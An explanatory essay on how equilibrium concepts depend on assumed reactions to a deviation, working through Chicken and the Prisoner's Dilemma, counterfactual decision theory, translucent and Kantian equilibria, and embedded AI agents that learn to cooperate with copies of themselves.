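# What Other Agents Are Assumed to Do When One Deviates: Reaction Rules in the Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Agent AI

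## What Nash equilibrium assumes about the other players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of plans, one for each participant, in which nobody would gain by changing their own plan while everyone else's stayed the same. Economists use the concept to analyse competing firms, and computer scientists use it to train and judge AI agents that play games or set prices against each other.

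Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed strategy, the others would keep theirs. Nobody observes this behaviour in equilibrium, because no player changes strategy there. Different assumptions about how the others would react can rule out some equilibria and create others.

### Games, policies and profiles

A game consists of players, each player's options, and each player's payoff in every possible outcome. Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, so a player prefers an outcome with a higher payoff. In the simplest case only the order of the numbers matters, and a payoff of 4 is better than a payoff of 2 but not twice as good.

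An action is a single move, such as one price or one turn of a steering wheel. A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a complete plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as a program that gives the player an action for every point at which they might have to choose. A profile is a list with one policy for each player. When every player moves once and nobody sees the others' moves first, a policy is just one action. Game theorists call such games simultaneous even if the moves happen at different times. For example, two firms that commit to marketing campaigns months apart are playing a simultaneous game if neither knows the other's choice when it commits.

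The game of Chicken is a standard example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If both go straight, they crash. In the table below, the first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff, and the second is driver 2's. Driver 1 chooses the row, and driver 2 chooses the column.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
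|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest reward, given what the others do. The best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which yields 4 instead of 2. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which yields 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

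Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which the drivers do not randomise, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The driver who swerves gets 1 and would get 0 by going straight, and the driver who goes straight gets 4 and would get 2 by swerving. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise their payoff from 2 to 4 by going straight. The crash is not an equilibrium either, because either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by swerving. If the drivers may choose at random, and the payoffs measure the strength of their preferences as well as the order, there is a third equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 1/3. Swerving and going straight then both give an average payoff of 4/3, so neither driver can gain by changing the odds.

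### What the payoff table leaves out

Whether either driver could gain by abandoning mutual swerving depends on whether the other would still swerve. Driver 1 earns 2 when both swerve. By going straight, driver 1 would earn 4 if driver 2 still swerved, but 0 if driver 2 also went straight. The table doesn't show which would happen, because it gives the result of every combination of choices but not how one driver's choice would vary with the other's.

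Bonanno notes in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the formal definition of a simultaneous game specifies the players' options and their rankings of the outcomes, but not what the players believe. An analyst who wants to call a choice rational or a strategy profile stable has to add assumptions about those beliefs.

What the analyst adds is a reaction rule: an assumption about what the other players would do if one player deviated, that is, changed its policy from the one in the profile under examination. In symbols, let s be a profile, let uᵢ(s) be player i's payoff in it, and let t be some other policy that player i could adopt. The rule Rᵢ(t, s) returns the policies that everyone except i would follow if i switched from its part of s to t. Then:

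*A profile s is stable under reaction rule R if, for every player i and every alternative policy t, uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t, Rᵢ(t, s)).*

The left side is what the player earns now, and the right side is what it would earn after the change, once the others have reacted according to R. The deviation gain is the right side minus the left side for the player's best alternative. A profile is stable when no player's deviation gain is positive.

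The symbol s₋ᵢ denotes the policies that the players other than i follow in s. Nash equilibrium uses the fixed-others rule, Rᵢ(t, s) = s₋ᵢ for every t, which means that the others keep their policies whatever player i switches to. The usual definition of Nash equilibrium includes this rule in a short phrase. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's wording, for example, no player could do better by changing strategy "given the strategies of all other players".

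### Chicken under three reaction rules

Two alternatives to the fixed-others rule show how much a profile's stability depends on it. Under a best-reply rule, the other driver responds to the deviation with the move that maximizes their own payoff. Under a copying rule, the other driver makes the same move as the deviator. For each profile, the table gives the larger of the two drivers' deviation gains. A positive number means the profile is unstable.

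| Profile (driver 1, driver 2) | Other driver's policy fixed | Other driver best-responds | Other driver copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Swerve, straight | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Straight, swerve | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Straight, straight | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| **Number of stable profiles** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

Under the best-reply rule, a driver who switches to going straight expects the other to swerve, for a payoff of 4. A driver would therefore switch from mutual swerving, which pays 2, or from swerving while the other goes straight, which pays 1. If both go straight and crash, a driver who switches to swerving expects the other to keep going straight, and gets 1 instead of 0. Every profile fails because the rule treats whichever driver deviates as the one who commits first and forces the other to adapt. Both drivers cannot have that advantage at once, but the test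 is applied to each driver separately, so each is assumed to have it in turn.

Under the copying rule, a driver who leaves mutual swerving expects a crash, with a payoff of 0 instead of 2, so mutual swerving becomes stable. The two Nash equilibria remain stable, because the driver who swerves would expect to drop from 1 to 0 by going straight, and the driver who goes straight would expect to drop from 4 to 2 by swerving. Only the crash is unstable, because a driver who swerved would expect the other to swerve too, giving both 2 instead of 0.

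The payoffs and the drivers' options are the same in all three columns. Mutual swerving is unstable in one analysis and stable in another only because the analyst assumes a different reaction.

Intermediate rules are possible as well. Suppose that both drivers are swerving, and that if one switched to going straight the other would copy with probability q and would otherwise keep swerving. The deviator would get 0 with probability q and 4 with probability 1 − q, an average of 4(1 − q). This is no more than 2 when q is at least 1/2. Below that point mutual swerving is unstable, just as it is under the fixed-others rule. (For this calculation, unlike the count of stable profiles, the sizes of the payoffs matter and not only their order.)

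Game theorists have studied reactions of this kind before. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) call players opaque if one player's change of strategy does not affect the others' strategies, and they observe that game theory traditionally assumes opacity. Translucent players may believe that a switch would leak out and cause others to switch too. Halpern and Pass model this with a function that takes the current state, a player and a new strategy for that player, and returns the resulting state. Since one change may set off a chain of others, they interpret the returned state as the one reached when the chain ends. They define a player as rational if no switch would raise that player's expected utility, given the state it would lead to. This has the same form as the stability condition above, with beliefs added. Unilateral deviations, which leave everyone else's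 strategies and beliefs unchanged, are a special case.

In the 1970s Nigel Howard studied games in which each player picks a rule for responding to the others' strategies, then a rule for responding to those rules, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass judge that such hierarchies have not proved useful in applications. No hierarchy arises if the reaction rule is something the analyst assumes or the deviating player believes, because nobody then has to announce or choose it.

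### Fixed actions and fixed policies

Holding another player's policy fixed is different from holding its action fixed whenever that player can observe something before moving. Suppose driver 2 sees driver 1's move in time to respond and follows the policy "do whatever driver 1 does". If driver 1 swerves, driver 2 also swerves, and both get 2. If driver 1 went straight instead, the fixed-others rule would keep driver 2's policy the same, so driver 2 would also go straight and driver 1 would get 0. An analyst who held driver 2's action fixed would wrongly conclude that driver 2 would still swerve and driver 1 would get 4. The correct payoff of 0 matches the one under the copying rule in the simultaneous game, because the reaction is now part of driver 2's policy. The fixed-others rule thus allows for any response that a policy already contains, but excludes changes to the policy itself.

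### Beliefs and counterfactuals

Making a decision means comparing alternatives. Robert Aumann wrote in 1995 that in a game, "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different". Most of the literature on simultaneous games leaves this step out. Hyun Song Shin noted in 1992 that where authors do not mention such hypothetical reasoning explicitly, "the assumptions are buried implicitly in the discussion". Both were working in epistemic game theory, which Aumann helped found and which describes what players know and believe about each other and derives their choices from that.

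Its basic tool is a model of a game, which adds beliefs to the payoff table. A model contains a set of states, each specifying what every player has decided to do and which states each player considers possible. In Bonanno's example of a coordination game, player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 chooses C or D. The pair (A, C) pays 2 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, the pair (B, D) pays 3 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, and the other pairs pay 0. In one state, player 1 has decided on A, expecting player 2 to choose C, while player 2 has decided on D, expecting player 1 to choose B. Each has mistakenly tried to accommodate the other, so both will get 0.

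Given these beliefs, whether player 1 is rational to choose A depends on what player 2 would do if player 1 chose B. Player 1 expects to earn 2 from A. If player 2 would choose C in any case, B would earn 0 and A is the right choice. If player 2 would choose D when player 1 chose B, then B would earn 3 and A is a mistake. The model describes what player 1 believes while choosing A, but not what would happen if player 1 chose B, so adding beliefs has only moved the gap in the payoff table.

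A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if I did X, then Y would happen", where the speaker does not in fact do X. In the standard philosophical account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the sentence is true in a given state of the world if Y holds in the most similar states where X is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one most similar state, and Lewis allowed several. Formal models represent these states with a selection function f. For a state ω and a proposition E, f(ω, E) is the set of states where E is true that are most similar to ω.

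The account leaves open which states count as nearest, and in games this is the difficult part. Any state in which player 1 chooses B must change either player 1's belief that player 2 chooses C or player 1's rationality. If player 1 still expects C, choosing B is irrational. For B to be a rational choice, player 1 must think D at least possible. Bonanno illustrates the same difficulty with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends, many of them sensible and afraid of heights, went mad at the same moment.

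The problem also arises in games where players move in turn. For these games, theorists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium, which are stricter tests of whether an equilibrium would survive a departure from the expected play. Bicchieri (1993), in *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements*, points out that an equilibrium may pass a test under one interpretation of the departure and fail under another, and that the refinements literature offers no general criterion for judging which interpretation is plausible.

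Whether a player's choice is rational depends on what the player believes would happen if they chose differently. Bonanno gives the example of a person who wants hot water and faces two taps with their labels swapped. Turning the tap marked "cold" would produce hot water, but someone who does not know about the swap still acts rationally in turning the one marked "hot". Likewise, whether it is rational for a driver to swerve depends on how that driver thinks the other would react to their going straight, even if the belief is wrong. An analyst can therefore judge the driver's rationality correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if the driver went straight. To predict that, the analyst needs to know how the other driver would actually react.

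### The independence condition

With this apparatus the hidden assumption of Nash equilibrium becomes a condition that one can write down. Let Bᵢ(ω) be the set of states that player i considers possible in state ω. Let σ₋ᵢ(ω′) be the choices of all the other players in state ω′, and let [x] be the proposition that player i chooses x. Let fᵢ be a selection function that represents player i's own suppositions, so that fᵢ(ω, [x]) contains the states that i would consider possible on the supposition of choosing x. Bonanno states the independence condition as follows, in slightly different notation:

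*For every state ω and every strategy x of player i, { σ₋ᵢ(ω′) : ω′ ∈ Bᵢ(ω) } = { σ₋ᵢ(ω′) : ω′ ∈ fᵢ(ω, [x]) }.*

The left side is the set of things player i thinks the others may be doing. The right side is the set of things i thinks they might do, supposing i chose x. The condition requires the two sets to be identical for every x. A driver who expects the other driver to swerve must therefore expect this whichever move she considers making. The copying rule breaks the condition because, under that rule, supposing that she goes straight changes what she expects the other driver to do.

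Bonanno also gives a causal version. It starts from a selection function that represents what would objectively happen, and requires player i to believe that its own choice would not change the others' choices. For simultaneous games, he finds no relevant difference between the two versions because both depend on the player's beliefs.

Some theorists regard the players' independence as part of what a payoff table means. Bonanno quotes William Harper, who treats causal independence as part of the idealisation behind the table, and Stalnaker, who held that one player's choices in such a game cannot influence another's actions or beliefs. On this view, drawing the table already commits the analyst to the fixed-others reaction rule, so a payoff table is the wrong model for drivers who can see each other's hands on the wheel. The analyst still has to judge whether the players are independent,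 but does so when choosing the model instead of the equilibrium concept.

The standard definition of a rational choice includes independence without mentioning it. If player i assigns probability p(s₋ᵢ) to the others choosing s₋ᵢ, then the choice of sᵢ is rational when, for every alternative t,

*Σ p(s₋ᵢ) uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(s₋ᵢ) uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ),*

where each sum runs over everything the others might do. The same probabilities p appear on both sides. A player who thought that the others might react to t would need a second set of probabilities on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) draws attention to a consequence. A textbook result holds that no belief can justify an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The result is valid only if players believe that the others' choices do not depend on their own.

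Three authors have compared the standard definition of rationality, from a 1987 paper by Aumann, with one that uses counterfactuals explicitly. In 1992, Shin represented a player's possible beliefs as points in a space and defined a distance between them. He defined this distance so that, at the nearest point where the player makes a different choice, the player assigns the same probabilities to the others' choices as before. He then proved that a player is rational by this measure exactly when the player is rational in Aumann's sense. Bonanno remarks that this is unsurprising, because Shin had made it an axiom that a player's beliefs about the others' choices don't depend on the player's own choice.

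Zambrano (2004) does not assume independence. Under his definition, both the deviation and the original choice are evaluated using what the player would believe in the nearest state where the deviation takes place. Bonanno illustrates the effect with a game that has the payoffs of Chicken. Both drivers go straight, and driver 1 correctly believes that driver 2 is going straight. In the nearest state where driver 1 swerves, driver 2 also swerves, and driver 1 believes this. Against a driver who swerves, going straight has a payoff of 4 and swerving has a payoff of 2, so driver 1's decision to go straight is rational under Zambrano's definition, even though the drivers crash. The decision is irrational under Aumann's definition, because given what driver 1 actually believes, swerving would yield 1 instead of 0.

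The stability condition with the copying rule also rejects the crash, even though it assumes the same reaction as Zambrano's example. It compares the 0 driver 1 earns now with the 2 driver 1 would earn after the switch, whereas Zambrano's test never uses the 0. The verdict therefore depends on which payoffs the analyst compares as well as on the reaction rule. Zambrano's definition and Aumann's coincide if we also require the player's beliefs about the other player to stay the same in the nearest state where the deviation occurs.

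In *The Equivalence of Bayes and Causal Rationality in Games*, Board (2006) defines a player as rational if the player believes that no alternative would cause a higher payoff than the one expected from the actual choice. Suppose a driver swerves and believes that the other driver is swerving too, but would go straight if the first went straight. This driver is rational by Board's definition, expecting 2 from swerving and 0 from going straight, but irrational by Aumann's. Board proved that the two definitions are equivalent under a condition of causal independence, and concluded that anyone who accepts the condition can keep Aumann's simpler framework. He acknowledged that the result depends on the players believing in causal independence, whether or not the belief is true.

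These equivalence results explain why the omission that Shin noticed is usually harmless. When the players believe that their choices are independent, writing out the counterfactuals does not change the conclusions. A critic of the standard definition therefore has to reject the assumption that players hold this belief. Whether a rational player must hold it is disputed, especially when the players are very similar to each other.

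Another way to avoid counterfactuals is to model players before they have decided. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, have argued that people who are still deliberating cannot have beliefs about what they will choose. No option is yet contrary to fact for them, so they think in the form "if I do this, that will happen". Bonanno favours this approach, which removes the need to say which state is nearest to the actual one. However, drivers who have not yet decided still need an expectation about the other driver for each of their own two possible moves. Those two expectations can be the same or different, so the issue of independence remains.

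Very little follows from rationality if an analyst drops the independence assumption without replacing it. Halpern and Pass examined players who are rational, believe the others would remain rational even after a deviation, believe the others believe this too, and so on. When deviations are unilateral, the strategies open to these players are the rationalizable ones, meaning those a player can justify with beliefs that treat everyone as rational. If players may instead expect any reaction to a deviation, a strategy is ruled out only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies.

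In some games this weak test leaves only one choice. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and whoever named the higher one receives an extra 0.5. Naming 1 brings at most 1, while naming any higher number brings at least 1.5, so 1 is ruled out. The same argument then rules out 2, and so on until only k is left. In Chicken the test rules out neither move. Swerving brings at most 2, going straight brings at least 0, and a driver can justify either with suitable beliefs about how the other will react.

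## Two similar agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Bonanno uses these payoffs, with player 1 choosing the row and player 2 the column:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
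| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is simultaneous, so a policy is a single action.

Under the fixed-others rule, both players should defect. Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 if the other cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the other defects. Since the gain is 1 in both cases, the expected gain is also 1, whatever the probability that the other cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

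### When the other player might match a defection

Suppose both players are cooperating, and player 1 believes that if she defected, player 2 would also defect with probability q and would otherwise still cooperate. Defecting then gives her 1 with probability q and 3 with probability 1 − q, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2q. Cooperating gives her 2, so it is at least as good as defecting when q is at least 1/2. Her deviation gain falls from +1 when q is 0 to −1 when q is 1.

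A player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate needs two probabilities. Let x be the probability that the other cooperates if she does, and y the probability that the other cooperates if she defects. Her expected payoff is 2x if she cooperates and 1 + 2y if she defects, so cooperating is at least as good when x − y is at least 1/2. Being confident that the other will cooperate is therefore not enough reason to cooperate herself. If she is 90% sure that the other will cooperate whatever she does, she should defect. If she thinks the other is 60% likely to cooperate when she cooperates and 5% likely when she defects, she should cooperate, for an expected payoff of 1.2 instead of 1.1.

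The usual reason to expect matching actions is that the players are alike. Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis defended versions of this argument in the 1970s, and a common example is a pair of identical twins. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for AI with the same payoffs. An agent has conclusive proof that its opponent is an exact copy, running the same decision-making algorithm. If the algorithm is deterministic and both copies receive the same input, they will choose the same action. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation gives each a higher payoff. Weaker similarities are common too. Two agents may come from the same base model, or may have separately reached similar solutions to similar problems.

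Even for exact copies, "if one of them defected" can describe two events. If a hardware fault flipped one copy's output from cooperate to defect, the other copy would still cooperate, and the faulty one would earn 3. If their shared program instead computed "defect", both would defect and earn 1 each. The fixed-others rule is correct for the hardware fault but not for the change in the program's output.

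### Causal and evidential reasoning

Two theories of rational choice differ over which probabilities a player should use here. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would bring about. Player 1's choice has no effect on player 2's, so she should use the same probabilities for player 2 whichever action she is considering. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what she should expect on learning that she had taken it. If p(b) is the probability that the other player chooses b, and p(b | a) is that probability given that she chooses a, the two theories assign these values to action a:

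*Causal value: Σ p(b) u(a, b)*

*Evidential value: Σ p(b | a) u(a, b)*

The causal value of defecting is always 1 higher than that of cooperating, as in the calculation with p above. The causal formula is this simple only because the choices are causally independent. The evidential value of cooperating is at least as high as that of defecting when x − y is at least 1/2. An evidential reasoner can agree that her choice has no influence on the other player and still cooperate, because her choice is good evidence of what a similar player is choosing.

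Bonanno reports the standard causal objection to the argument from similarity. Even if both players are certain to choose alike, each could still choose differently. A rational player has to consider all the outcomes she could bring about, including those she is sure will not happen. On this view, a player facing her twin should compare the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation with the 3 she would get by defecting alone, and defect.

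### Whether the belief can be rational

A player who expects the other player to defect if she does violates the independence condition. By Harper's and Stalnaker's account of what a payoff table means, she has misunderstood the game.

Bonanno judges whether a choice is rational by the player's own beliefs, as in his example of the swapped taps. By this standard, cooperation is rational for a player who thinks that the other player will do whatever she does. A critic of this conclusion must therefore show that the belief itself violates some principle of rationality.

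Logical consistency alone does not rule out this belief, because the principles of coherent belief revision place no general limits on what a person expects under a supposition. The objection has to be that player 1 believes in an effect that cannot exist, since player 2 chooses without knowing player 1's choice.

Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green looked for a case in which two choices must match although neither influences the other. They modeled it on the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which measurements on two separated particles give correlated results. They concluded that a similar link between two agents' choices is coherent. According to Bonanno, they acknowledged that this reading of the similarity assumption may be controversial.

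In Wolfgang Spohn's explanation, which needs no physics of that kind, two players' choices may have a common cause, such as a shared upbringing or, for software, a shared program. Each choice then carries information about the other. Bonanno points out that game theorists already accept this reasoning when a third party uses it. In an example of Aumann's, player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 both went to business school but does not know what business schools teach. Player 3 can reasonably expect the two to act alike, while accepting that they decide independently. It is hard to see why player 1 may not hold the same belief about herself and player 2.

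A causal theorist can answer that player 3 is only predicting, whereas player 1 is choosing one of the two correlated actions. A shared education explains why two people usually act alike, but it doesn't imply that one would have acted differently if the other had. This answer does more to support the causal use of the belief than to show that the belief is incoherent. Bonanno concludes that expecting a match may be implausible or far-fetched without being irrational. The case for expecting a match is strong for two copies of a program with the same input, and weak for two strangers who share only the symmetry of the payoff table.

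A player can also be mistaken in believing that her opponent's choice is independent of hers. Bonanno imagines a player whose opponent is, unknown to her, a computer programmed to mirror her choice. She would earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, but if she believes the opponent will defect whatever she does, defecting is rational for her.

### Equilibrium concepts that replace the fixed-others rule

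Several theorists have built this kind of belief into the definition of equilibrium. Spohn's dependency equilibrium, from 2003, is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions. Every action that a player takes with positive probability must have at least as high an evidential value as any alternative. Conditional probabilities are undefined for actions that have probability zero, so Spohn uses a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … that give every action positive probability and approach the distribution p in question. The condition is that, for every player i, every action a with positive probability under p, and every alternative a′,

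*lim Σ pᵣ(b | a) uᵢ(a, b) ≥ lim Σ pᵣ(b | a′) uᵢ(a′, b).*

Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium because pᵣ can put probability 1 − εᵣ on both players cooperating and εᵣ on both defecting, with εᵣ shrinking to zero. The other player then cooperates given cooperation, for a payoff of 2, and defects given defection, for a payoff of 1. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because another sequence can make the choices independent. In one mixed equilibrium, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/8. Then x is 3/4 and y is 1/4, so both actions have an evidential value of 1.5. The definition thus permits cooperation without predicting it, since the analyst can choose the sequence.

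Halpern and Pass give the other player a way to find out about a planned deviation. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too, suing has an expected cost of εp. The firm does not sue if εp is greater than r. When the penalty is ten times the reward, a leak probability just above one in ten is enough to deter the firm. In Bonanno's game the ratio is two to one, which again gives a threshold of 1/2.

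Stalnaker's view suggests modelling the leak as a move in a larger game. Halpern and Pass found this awkward because the analyst would have to specify how players respond to leaks, to leaks of those responses, and so on without limit. It would also be unclear what "intending" to sue means if a firm can always revise its plan. They prefer to leave the game as it is and describe what each player believes would happen after a switch.

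Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, define a translucent equilibrium as a strategy profile that each player expects to do at least as well by following as by switching, given what that player believes the others would do after a switch. They prove that such beliefs exist exactly when, for every alternative action, some response by the others would leave the deviator no better off. Mutual cooperation meets this condition because a player who defected would get 1 instead of 2 if the other player also defected. Mutual defection meets it too, as does every Nash equilibrium.

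The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny's perfectly transparent equilibrium is a more demanding concept. It assumes that each player correctly predicts the others' choices, and would have predicted them correctly had they been different. In games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes, the analyst finds it by elimination. Each round removes the outcomes that give some player less than that player could guarantee among the outcomes still remaining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where someone gets 0 and leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

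In the simplest form of the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, for symmetric games, each player chooses the action they would most like everyone to take. Here that action is cooperation, because each player gets 2 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Allowing random choices doesn't change this. If everyone cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p, which is highest when p is 1. Roemer's players aren't predicting what others will do, and they don't have to believe that anyone would copy them. They treat "what if everyone did that?" as the right way to choose, and the copying rule expresses a norm of fairness or solidarity.

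| Concept | What a player supposes would follow its deviation | Stable profiles in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The other keeps the same policy | Both defect |
| Dependency | Whatever the chosen correlation implies | Both cooperate; both defect; some mixtures |
| Translucent | The other may notice and switch | Both cooperate; both defect; some mixtures |
| Perfectly transparent | The other would have predicted it | Both cooperate |
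| Kantian | Everyone deviates alike | Both cooperate |

It is not an equilibrium under any of these concepts for one player to cooperate with certainty while the other defects with certainty. The cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, however the other player reacted.

Fourny's and Roemer's concepts agree on this game but not in general. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, Roemer's rule selects mutual swerving if the drivers cannot randomise, while Fourny's procedure eliminates every outcome. Each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, so the procedure first eliminates the crash. Each driver can then guarantee 4 by going straight, because the only remaining outcome in which that driver goes straight gives them 4. No outcome gives both drivers 4, so the procedure eliminates the rest.

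### Experiments on people

People often cooperate in one-shot games with anonymous strangers. Capraro and Halpern asked whether translucency could explain when they do. They describe a player who intends to cooperate by two numbers: β, the probability that the other player cooperates, and α, the probability that the other would detect a switch to defection and defect in response. Cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit b. A player who cooperates expects βb − c, and one who switches expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is therefore rational when

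*αβb ≥ c.*

Bonanno's payoffs correspond to b = 2 and c = 1, apart from a constant. A player who is sure that the other cooperates (β = 1) needs α to be at least 1/2, as before.

If a population contains players with many different values of α and β, the formula implies that more of them will cooperate as the benefit rises or the cost falls, and experiments show this pattern. Capraro and Halpern derived similar conditions for three other games. One is the Public Goods game, in which N people decide how much of a dollar to pay into a common pool, and each dollar paid in returns ρ dollars to every player, with ρ below 1. Contributing everything is rational when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.4, the product αβ must reach 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.17 in a group of ten. Experiments have found more cooperation in larger groups and with higher returns. In price competition, experiments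 find less cooperation as sellers are added. The condition is also harder to meet with more sellers, because a seller who keeps its price high earns nothing if any rival undercuts it.

Several rival explanations do worse on these regularities. One widely used model, in which players make random errors but choose actions with higher payoffs more often, can never predict more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while experiments have found close to 80% when the benefit was ten times the cost. Capraro and Halpern also cite a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 63% of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice and about 90% did when they knew it. Translucency predicts a difference in this direction, because a player who has already chosen cannot react to a deviation. Evidential reasoning also predicts it, because a player's own action is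 no longer evidence about the other's action once that action is known.

This is indirect evidence about what people believe. A model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains all the regularities in the four games without assuming any beliefs about reactions. Capraro and Halpern tried to separate the two explanations with an experiment in which a person either gains a sum at another's expense or gives up the same sum to the other. About 25% gave it up, which the Charness–Rabin model does not predict. But translucency explains this result only if it means that a person's social group might learn of the action and approve, which is different from a reaction by the other player.

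Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that nobody had measured α directly. They also accept that the belief is probably unjustified in a laboratory, where strangers play over computers and cannot read each other's faces. They suggest that people bring it with them from everyday life, where others often do notice and respond. The experiments may therefore help to explain why people cooperate, but they are not evidence that the other participant would have reacted.

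### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues show how beliefs about other agents' reactions can arise from learning. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, including any other agents in it, and updates their probabilities as it makes observations. It treats its own policy as separate from that environment. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. Such an agent learns from its own actions as well as its observations.

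Before acting, the agent considers each available action in turn, updates its hypotheses as if it had taken that action, and predicts what would follow. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In a repeated game with one other player, its prediction that the other will choose b, given the history h and its own action a, is

*ρ(b | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) π_λ(b | h),*

where the sum runs over the universes λ. The term π_λ(b | h) is the probability that the other player chooses b in universe λ. It does not depend on a, so within every universe the players choose independently. The agent's action affects only w, the weight that it gives to each universe. If the agent thinks it may be facing a copy of itself, considering defection makes it give more weight to universes in which both copies defect. The reasoning is evidential, and the reaction rule comes out of the agent's beliefs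 about which universe it is in.

Meulemans and colleagues show how this can lead to cooperation. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so each round is effectively a one-shot game and the history serves only as evidence about the other agent. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy (this α is not Capraro and Halpern's). If the other is not a copy, the agent assumes that its policy was drawn independently from the same pool. The difference x − y between the two conditional probabilities then equals the agent's current belief that it faces a copy, so it cooperates once that belief exceeds 1/2.

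Suppose that α is 0.2. Both agents defect in the first round, and because they are in fact identical, their actions match. A match is more likely between copies than between independent policies, so each agent's belief in the copy hypothesis rises. After k rounds of mutual defection it is α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ), where mₖ is the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect in all k rounds against a defector. With mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, chosen here for illustration, the beliefs develop as follows:

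| Mutual defections so far | mₖ | Belief that the other is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate, but this outcome depends on the prior α. In this illustration mₖ never falls below 0.1, so if α were 1/11 or less, the belief would never pass 1/2 and both agents would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because describing one policy used twice takes about half as much information as describing two different policies. This gives an agent reason to take the copy hypothesis seriously before it has evidence, but any particular opponent may still not be a copy.

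They define two equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own conditional predictions, and those predictions match actual play. Agents may still hold different beliefs about what would follow an action that nobody takes. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents evaluate such actions with the same distribution q over the universes considered possible. A designer might supply q, for example by stipulating that both players run the same program.

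The distribution q therefore serves as a reaction rule. If q allows only matched actions, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and mutual defection is not, because a defector who switched to cooperating would expect 2 instead of 1. If q instead has the other player keep its actual policy whatever the deviator does, embedded equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

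The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all past actions. For any margin ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies are exact best responses to beliefs that lie within ε of the true distribution of future play. This is an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents also have the same beliefs about universes, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs instead treat their own policies and the others' as independent, the theorem reduces to an older result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem does not imply that embedded agents will cooperate.

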